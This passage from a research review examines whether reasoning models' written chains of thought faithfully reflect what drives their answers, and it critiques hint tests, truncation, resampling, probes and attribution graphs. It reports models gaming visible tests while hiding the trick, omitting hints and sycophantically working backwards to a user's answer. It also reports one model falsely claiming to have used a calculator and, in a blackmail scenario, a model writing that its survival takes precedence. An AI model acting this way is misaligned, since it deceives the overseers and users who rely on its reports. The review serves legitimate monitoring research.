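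Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models and reports a much lower rate of mentioning the hint, 20.7%. But Mehta counted every question with a hint, including those where the model ignored it. A model that ignores a hint has no particular reason to mention it, so this figure is weak evidence about faithfulness. Mehta also searched the models' responses for keywords, and some developers keep the trace out of the response. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0% of cases, but given Young's result for GPT-OSS-120B, we may be able to infer very little about its reasoning from that.

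Mehta's study is more useful for its tests of different instructions. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they reported hints (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the rate at which they followed wrong hints rose by 23.7 points.

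I'm somewhat suspicious of the 100% and 68.2% figures. The keyword list included "hint", "metadata" and "notice", so a reply that there were no hints would apparently have counted as reporting one. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on keywords and is a good reason not to add such an instruction casually.

After each answer, Mehta also asked whether the model had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the time the answer was yes. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. But the question was still in the conversation, so the model could have first found the hint when asked, which makes its reply weak evidence about the original reasoning.

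### Omissions and nudges

Zaman and Srivastava mainly object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave things out of their explanations, and we don't usually call that lying.

To support this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question where a model had followed a hint, and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a batch of $k$ would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, came close to 90% in batches of 16. They argue that the model can report the hint, but that any one trace may happen to omit it.

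This is less impressive than it sounds. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, a batch of 16 would contain at least one mention with probability

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

The result is compatible with a model that leaves the hint out of 87% of its traces, and a user normally sees only one trace. Two other small models stayed below 50% even with the professor hint, and larger batches barely helped when the hints were in metadata or visual marks.

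Their second experiment is better. It measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$
$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

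where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. To take invented numbers again, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% on the plain question with its own trace. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises it to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Removing the hint but putting in the trace that the model wrote under its influence raises it to 30%, an indirect effect of 20 points.

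With the professor hint, all three small models showed a clear indirect effect, often about as large as the direct one, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The traces therefore helped change the answer. This counts against the idea, at least as a general account, that models settle on the hinted answer and then write a trace that plays no part in choosing it.

But it does not make the traces trustworthy. The invented divisions that end in the teacher's 42 would show an indirect effect too.

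A related objection is that a hint may influence many steps without being a step itself. For example, a model might raise nine considerations in its trace, each equally likely to favour B or C, and choose the answer that most of them favour. If a hint raises each consideration's chance of favouring C from 50% to 60%, the chance of choosing C rises from 50% to 73%. No single step depends on the professor, so the model has no obvious place to write "because the professor said so". Zaman and Srivastava found some support for this in the model's activations. Words related to the hint often appeared there when the trace changed direction, for example around "however", but did not appear in the trace itself.

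I find this explanation plausible for many hint-test results, and it makes claims that models hide their reasons seem exaggerated. It doesn't fit well with the reward-hacking traces Anthropic describes, in which the model abruptly switched from the right answer to the hinted one. It also offers readers little reassurance, because a trace built from slightly biased choices looks like any other argument.

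### Clues that take work to use

The hints described so far are easy to use because the model only has to copy a letter. If a model needs its written reasoning to make sense of a hint, it has to do some of that work in the text. METR tested whether the reasoning is more informative in such cases.

METR collected hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model failed to solve in ten attempts. It then supplied 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a software log that gave the answer, 4,056, as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a 54-character Latin phrase. To measure a clue's difficulty, METR checked how often the model could decode it without writing any reasoning.

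METR scored the traces by two standards. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step of decoding it. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace fails the strict standard because it credits a dream instead of the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows each step of the arithmetic.

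By the relaxed standard, the results were close to perfect. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found three in which the trace plausibly showed neither the steps nor the clue. Hard clues made the models write out their steps, but the models often didn't mention that the steps came from the clue, so they remained unreliable by the strict standard.

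A reasoning trace may be enough for an overseer to tell whether a model used a clue, even when the trace is unfaithful. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, another model's trace and its answer, but not the clue, and asked whether that model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did about as well on trivial clues, where the traces were often unfaithful. Presumably a model that struggles with a hard problem and then produces the right number looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a clue.

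The set-up probably made the detector look more accurate than it is. The runs without clues used easier problems, so the detector could have picked up on difficulty rather than clue use. METR also had to use an odd prompt to push the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR expects traces to be much less informative about simple influences, such as a job applicant's sex or a wish to agree with the user.

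### How much depends on the scorer

A person, or more often another model, has to decide whether a trace verbalises a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rates were 74.4% with keyword rules, 82.6% with the rules plus a panel of three models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The rules and panel gave 94.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Sonnet gave 74.8% on the same traces, so scoring alone accounts for a difference of 20 points. Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for R1. The gap between 39% and 95% should not be attributed entirely to scoring, because Young's hints were more explicit and the version of R1 may have changed.

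Most of the disagreement is over what counts as acknowledging the hint. A trace may mention the professor, work through the options and settle on the professor's answer. The keyword rules count any mention, while Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the rules and panel accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. The choice of method also affects how models compare, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first of twelve under the rules and panel but seventh under Sonnet.

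Zaman and Srivastava's judge illustrates another problem. Its individual verdicts are unreliable, even though it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Few of their traces verbalised the hint, so a judge could score well by nearly always answering no. When theirs answered yes, it was right 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the traces that did verbalise the hint. They repeated two of their other analyses on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

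### What silence in a trace is worth

A figure such as 25% or 39% depends so much on the hint, the judge and the choice of cases that it describes one experiment, not a property of the model. Comparing figures across studies is therefore mostly uninformative. The evidence also falls well short of showing that models knowingly conceal their reasons.

The more modest claim that a factor can decide a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning still holds. The objections about incompleteness and nudging are consistent with it and explain how this happens. Even under Young's most generous scoring method, 17% of the answers that a hint had changed came with no acknowledgement of the hint. A trace that doesn't mention two job candidates' sex is therefore very weak evidence that their sex made no difference. When a problem requires the model to write out its working, there is better reason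 to expect the important steps to appear, though METR's strict results suggest that the trace may not show where those steps came from.

Anyone who suspects that a particular factor influenced an answer can change that factor and ask again, as Matton and colleagues did with the nurses. This works even when the developer hides the trace, because it requires only the answers. Luo and colleagues have turned the idea into a procedure that doesn't require choosing a factor in advance. A second model lists the facts in the question, checks which ones the explanation cites, and deletes the rest. The first model then answers the shortened question from scratch.

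When a question contained a planted opinion, the unaided models rarely mentioned it: Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 on Chen and colleagues' formula and Gemma 4 12B scored 0.120. The procedure raises this score to 1 by construction, so the increase proves nothing. A more informative measure is the correlation between how much each part of the question affects the answer and how often the explanation cites it as an influence. This correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

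The procedure changes the answer to fit the explanation, which is desirable if the explanation omits a job candidate's sex. It could do harm if the explanation omits something that should matter, such as a patient's allergy, because the model would then answer without that information.

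## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

If a model relies on its chain of thought, damaging the chain should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) built four tests on this idea in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and researchers still use them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), for example, uses them to argue that chains are more faithful in languages with less training text.

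### Lanham's four tests

Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out a particular way a chain could mislead, but none of the tests can show that a chain is faithful.

Two of these experiments test whether a model settled on its answer before writing its reasoning. In early answering, the experimenters cut the chain of reasoning short and ask for the answer. If it matches the answer from the full chain, the missing sentences probably made no difference. In the mistake test, another model puts an error into one sentence, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of people own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of all people own at least four, which is 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

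Replacing the chain with a row of dots tests whether the chain helps only by giving the model extra computation that it doesn't write down. Paraphrasing tests whether the chain's exact wording encodes useful information that a reader wouldn't see. A second model, which cannot see the question, rewords the start of the chain, and the original model finishes it. Accuracy should fall if the original wording encoded such information.

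### Area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues summarise the truncation results in one number. Suppose a task produces chains of four sentences, and the experimenters cut them at every possible point (these figures are invented):

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full chain | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Plotting the second row against the fraction of the chain kept, and joining the points with straight lines, gives a curve. The area under it is

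$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.4}{2} + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + \tfrac{1.0}{2}\right) = 0.70,$$

so the area over the curve is 0.30. Chains of other lengths have their own curves, and the task's score is an average weighted by how common each length is. If 60% of chains have four sentences and score 0.30, and the rest have three and score 0.20, the task scores 0.26.

A score of 0 means that cutting the chain short never changes the answer. The practical maximum is below 1, because a guess sometimes matches the full-chain answer. With four sentences and five options, a model that could only guess until it reached the last sentence would score 0.70.

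### Results by task and model size

The main experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Five of them show the range:

| Task | Area over the curve, early answering | Area over the curve, inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy from writing a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
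| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The chain changed more than 60% of the algebra answers but fewer than 10% of the answers on the three easiest science sets. The model's reliance on its chain did not match the gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, the model relied heavily on its chain but gained almost no accuracy, presumably because the chain spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

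Filler dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference. However, nobody had trained these models to make use of filler dots or codes hidden in the wording.

Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and rose as the sums got longer. Better models may still need written steps for harder sums, so these results don't show that they are simply less faithful. The scores depend on how hard the task is for the particular model, so scores from 2023 are weak evidence about today's models, which solve far harder problems.

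### When the model repairs the damage

Reasoning models often check their own work, which makes the mistake test hard to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata altered the traces of nine open reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia, then sampled eight continuations of each altered trace. In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations almost always reached the right answer, though early alterations did more harm than late ones. When a false rule about multiplying by 9 was inserted, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

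Under Lanham's scoring, an unchanged answer suggests that the model ignored its written reasoning. Here the model used that reasoning, rejected the error and said so in writing. A low score on the mistake test can occur in either case, so someone has to read the text after the error to tell which happened.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show where its answer came from. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B sometimes reached the right answer after an error was planted in its reasoning, even though the visible reasoning stayed wrong. This happened on 20.1% of school word problems and 10.8% of harder ones. For three DeepSeek-R1 models, the rate on the harder problems ranged from 41% to 59%. The models may have corrected the error internally, or they may have disregarded the written reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the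 answer.

One way to stop the model from correcting a damaged step in later text is to delete everything after that step, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does. The paper then looks for the "reasoning horizon", the position where damage has the greatest effect on the answer.

Paraphrasing also affects reasoning models differently. It lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration that von Recum and colleagues tried. This is weak evidence of a hidden code, because a loss of expressed doubt is a simpler explanation. Paraphrasing cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models then wrote shorter traces, so they probably did less checking.

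### Text the model would not have written

A model may treat text inserted into its reasoning differently from text it wrote itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with a scenario in which models can blackmail someone over an affair. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had almost no effect. The experimenters then resampled the model until it produced its own sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. Edits can therefore badly understate how much a thought matters when the model produces it itself.

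Text the model did not write can also have a very large effect if it amounts to an order. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. When the trace was left alone, the expected item (Einstein, in this example) appeared in over 99% of answers. They then started the trace with a resolution to avoid that item, giving either hatred of humans or something milder as the reason. The item then appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason. This shows that the models follow what is in their traces. It is much weaker evidence about how they use reasoning they wrote themselves, which rarely begins with a command.

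Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the hateful reason in 1% to 18% of replies and the milder one in 14% to 71%. In a control where the reason was uncontroversial, such as Newton having lived too early, they gave it in over 95% of replies. But the researchers apparently asked the question after every run, including those where the item was still on the list. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 26% of runs with the hateful reason and 44% with the milder one, so its rates are probably too low. This problem can explain little of the result for the two Qwen models, which usually left the item out.

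Text edits might overstate a step's role too. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models chains of lookups among invented names. Replacing a name in the written reasoning changed the 4-billion-parameter model's answer to the predicted alternative in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the activations at that step, the figure was 76.9%. They conclude that text edits exaggerate faithfulness. But replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so the method may miss some real effects. A more informative result is that in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rate for activations fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

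### Which sentences carry the answer

Resampling can also identify the sentences that matter most. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, restarted a model 100 times from each sentence in a trace. They compared the answers when the model kept sentence $S$ with the answers when it wrote something of a different meaning, $T$:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A \mid T)\;\|\;p(A \mid S)\,\right]$$

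$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal instead, which gave 419,430 and led to the correct answer, 19. Restarts showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but early answering did not show it because the model had not yet done the calculation.

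Across the whole set of traces, early answering again gave the most weight to calculations, while resampling gave more weight to plans and to sentences where the model reconsidered its approach, which the paper calls thought anchors. Once a model has chosen a method, the calculations mostly follow, so replacing one rarely changes the outcome. The main evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 traces on ten problems, which is a small base for a general claim about reasoning.

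A model may also return to an idea after the experimenters have removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. An overseer would probably be wrong to read the statement about survival as the model's motive, but it would still be a good reason to look more closely.

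### Steps that look useless one at a time

The invented trace computed the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in two ways, with Euclid's algorithm and with shared factors. If an experimenter corrupts one method, the other still gives 21, so both would appear unnecessary in a test that alters one step at a time.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step twice. They change its numbers slightly, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the earlier steps altered as well. Each time, they force an immediate answer and record how much the change affects the probability of the original answer. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two effects. Suppose that altering the line about shared factors lowers the probability of 21 from 0.99 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The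 score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21.$$

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or lower. On a set of competition mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

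These models clearly write many steps they don't need. But the score uses forced answers, so it has the same weakness as early answering. It could count a sentence that redirects the rest of the trace as decorative because the sentence doesn't help the model answer immediately. That can't be the whole explanation, since most of the decorative steps were calculations, but "decorative" is still too strong a word for what the score measures.

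### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting a fact from the written reasoning doesn't remove it from the model's parameters, so Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) alter the model itself in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They take one sentence from a chain, briefly train the model to make its content words less likely, and ask the question again without letting the model write out any reasoning. If the answer changes, they conclude that the sentence expressed something the model had been using. They also checked for wider damage and found that about 95% or more of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

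They tested four small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did. They treat the figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may have another way to reach the same answer.

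The bound may not hold, because some sentences only state the answer, and unlearning one of those could change the answer even if the model didn't use the sentence to reach it. The test also included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain, so it measures whether a chain describes knowledge the model uses internally, not whether the model needs the text.

People's ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer were a poor guide to which sentences mattered, correlating at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning a sentence.

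### Reasoning that works but misleads

A sentence in a model's written reasoning can help cause an answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. Macar and colleagues collected 40 reasoning traces in which a professor's hint had led a model to a wrong answer, but the trace never mentioned the professor. They removed the hint from the question and gave the model the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on. The model became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer as they included more of the trace, as one would expect if the hint had slightly influenced many steps.

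Jia and colleagues, whose information-flow account asks whether the prompt affects the answer through the chain or directly, tried to make such influences visible through training. Their main measure doesn't edit the text. It estimates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token, $g_t$, and calculates the chain's share of the total:

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{chain}} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

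They prefer measuring sensitivity to tiny changes to blocking the model's access to part of the text, because the blocking measures become erratic when a model is nearly certain of its answer. But sensitivity to tiny changes may not predict the effect of replacing a whole step.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. The researchers then changed the guess in either the prompt or the written reasoning. As training went on, the answer depended more on the copy in the prompt. Four modified training methods all led the model to mention the guess more often in its reasoning. With the method in which only the reasoning tokens directly affected the weight updates, the model also gave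 many more right answers when the guess was wrong.

A second experiment rewarded models for repairing programs so that they passed visible tests. The models learned to write a table of the expected outputs, even though the example prompt in the paper includes an instruction not to. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the trick was almost never visible in the trace. Three of the four modified methods made it visible much more often, but the cheating continued. The trace in the published example contains no admission of cheating, but it does contain a draft of the cheating program, which is enough for a monitor that recognises such code.

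### The methods compared

| Method | What the experimenters change | What they measure | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | They cut off the end of the chain | How often the answer stays the same | Whether an early sentence matters through the steps it leads to |
| Inserting a mistake | One sentence | Whether the final answer changes | Whether an unchanged answer means that the model ignored the error or repaired it |
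| Filler | The whole chain becomes dots | Accuracy | Whether the model could use readable sentences as filler |
| Paraphrasing | The wording | Accuracy | Whether a drop comes from a lost code or a change of style |
| Injecting a thought (Hao and colleagues) | They add a resolution to the trace | Whether the answer follows it, and whether the model later gives it as the reason | How much the model relies on reasoning it wrote itself |
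| Replacing activations (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane) | The network's activations at one step | Whether the answer switches to a predicted alternative | Whether a failure means that the step was unused or that the method missed its effect |
| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues, Macar and colleagues) | The model writes a different sentence of its own | The distribution of final answers | Whether an influential sentence gives the real reason |
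| True-Thinking Score (Zhao and colleagues) | Numbers in a step, with earlier steps intact or altered | The probability of the original answer when forced at once | Whether a step redirects later reasoning |
| Unlearning a step (Tutek and colleagues) | The model's weights | Whether the answer given without a chain changes | Whether the model needed the written text |
| Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint (Macar and colleagues) | The prompt, while part of the trace stays | How often the model gives the hinted answer | What the hint does directly, outside the trace |
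| Sensitivity to tokens (Jia and colleagues) | Nothing in the text, only tiny changes to its numerical form | The chain's share of the answer's sensitivity | What would happen if a whole step changed |

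## Evidence from inside the network

Anyone with a model's weights can record every activation involved in producing an answer, but the record is a huge set of unlabelled numbers. Researchers mostly use two tools to interpret it, probes and attribution graphs.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They can use one to study when a model settles on its answer to a multiple-choice question. They run the model on thousands of questions, save its activations and final answers, and train the probe to predict the answers from the activations. They then test it on new questions. If it predicts well from activations halfway through the written reasoning, information about the model's final answer was already present at that point.

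This doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe might read a job candidate's sex from the activations of a model that ignores it. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may be too simple. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that standard linear probes, which read one token's activations at a time, did little better than chance at predicting a model's final answer from its trace. A probe that learned which tokens to attend to succeeded. In simplified form, it computes

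$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $h_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the weight the probe gives that token, and $W$ turns the weighted sum into a score for each option.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with a probe.

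Individual neurons make poor units for such a diagram because each tends to have several unrelated functions. Researchers therefore build a replacement model, which swaps parts of the network for components that are easier to interpret (*Circuit Tracing*). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. Their replacement model has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The diagram shows which features are active on a prompt and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others.

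Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated the ones for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a probe can give because it shows that the answer depends on the Texas step. It doesn't show that this is the only route, and the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

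The method misses a lot because the replacement model reproduces the original's activations imperfectly and copies its attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Those cases show that a mechanism exists in one model, but not how common it is.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

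For 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised table to find that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. Yet the graph for 95 in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum on its own.

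A separate experiment supports the claim that Claude uses a memorised addition table. The feature for 6 plus 9 also helps Claude predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the answer is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between Claude's method of adding and its explanation of that method to the way it learned each one. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the one. It separately learned its own method of adding during training, and nothing required the two to agree.

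This case shows that asking a model how it got an answer is a poor way to find out, but it is not an example of an unfaithful chain of thought. The prompt told Claude to answer in one word, so it wrote no reasoning first, and an explanation given afterwards can't have helped produce the 95. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, those steps might have been a real part of the calculation, even if the 15 itself came from a memorised table.

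Explanations given after an answer are still sometimes accurate. In another of the study's cases, Claude had to choose one more symptom to ask about for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the signs suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Claude answered. Suppressing them changed Claude's most likely answer to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. The explanation may have been accurate because doctors' written explanations follow much the same steps as the model's computation, whereas few people describe adding numbers the way Claude does it.

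### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that Claude wrote before its answer, which bears more directly on chains of thought. In each problem, Claude had to find cos(23423), which it can't readily do internally, and multiply the result by 5.

In one version, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which was false because it had none. The graph also showed no sign of a real calculation, so Claude was apparently guessing, though the researchers acknowledge that the method misses too much to rule out a hidden computation.

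In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude's reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph showed that features for the user's 4 had combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce the 0.8, so Claude had in effect divided 4 by 5. Suppressing these features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's reasoning ended at the new number.

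The control problem was the square root of 0.64, which Claude could compute. It worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer whatever answer the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

This is a real counterpart to the invented divisions that end in the teacher's 42. It is also hard to spot by checking the arithmetic, because the true cosine (with the angle in radians) is about 0.755, and a reader could easily attribute the difference to rounding.

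The graph adds a mechanism to the findings of the hint tests, at least for this prompt. Zaman and Srivastava's results suggested that hints often work by changing many steps slightly. Here the hint fixed one particular number, so hints don't always work that way. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a reasoning model, and the researchers picked a prompt where they already suspected what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why Claude used the user's answer at all, because the method doesn't trace what determines where attention goes.

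### Writing on after the answer is readable

Each attribution graph covers a single token, so the method is awkward for reasoning traces that are thousands of tokens long. Boppana and colleagues used probes to study whole traces from two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They took easier questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

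At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- The probe read the activations.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, as in Lanham's truncation test.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had committed to, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the reader can, the model is writing as though the question were still open. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it by comparing how fast the two accuracies rise over the trace, averaging the gap

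$$\left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}\right|$$

over successive stretches of text. A value near zero means that the text and the activations gain information about the answer at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
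| GPT-OSS-120B, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's results fit the simple explanation that models write reasoning for show on easy questions and really reason on hard ones. GPT-OSS's results fit it only loosely, since its figures for hard questions are still more than half of those for easy ones.

One easy question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. As soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question, the probe assigned over 90% confidence to option B. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. In 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that.

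But a model can still change its answer after a probe has predicted it with high confidence. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that matched Python 2 syntax. The 38th step of the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Some of the text that appears to have no effect may therefore be checking that only occasionally changes the answer.

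Cutting traces short gives some idea of how much the checking improves accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On the easier questions, this cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder questions, a threshold of 80% halved token use and again kept 97%. Much of the text was unnecessary for getting the answer right, but the small loss of accuracy suggests that some of it helped.

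Boppana and colleagues favour an explanation based on how models are trained, although the word "performative" suggests an audience. Rewarding right answers tends to keep the text relevant and mostly true, but it gives the model little reason to be brief or to state an answer as soon as it has one. The measure also depends on the reader's instructions, which were to name an answer only if the text supported one. A trace that weighs every option before choosing will therefore score as performative if the probe can predict the choice early.

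Boppana and colleagues also looked at remarks where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. They write in their abstract that these remarks occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but their counts show a weaker pattern. Such remarks made up 2.0% of steps in the traces that stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% of steps in the others. A remark like "wait" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but far from proof. Whether these remarks came before or after a shift in confidence varied between models and with the researchers' choice of settings.

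Model size also mattered. On the easier questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance, while the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost immediately. A small model can need substantial reasoning to answer a question that a large model answers with almost none, which agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models relied less on their chains of thought.

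Du and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty with their restarts, which don't require looking inside the network. In traces from Qwen3 models, they looked for steps that changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Responses to the hardest competition problems nearly always contained at least one such step, more often than responses to school word problems did. The agreement between such different methods is fairly good evidence that written reasoning matters more on hard problems. It also suggests that traces on any fixed set of questions will become less informative as models improve.

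### A detector trained on internal states

If faithful and unfaithful traces differ in their activations, a classifier might distinguish them. Wang, He and colleagues built such a classifier in October 2026 (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*).

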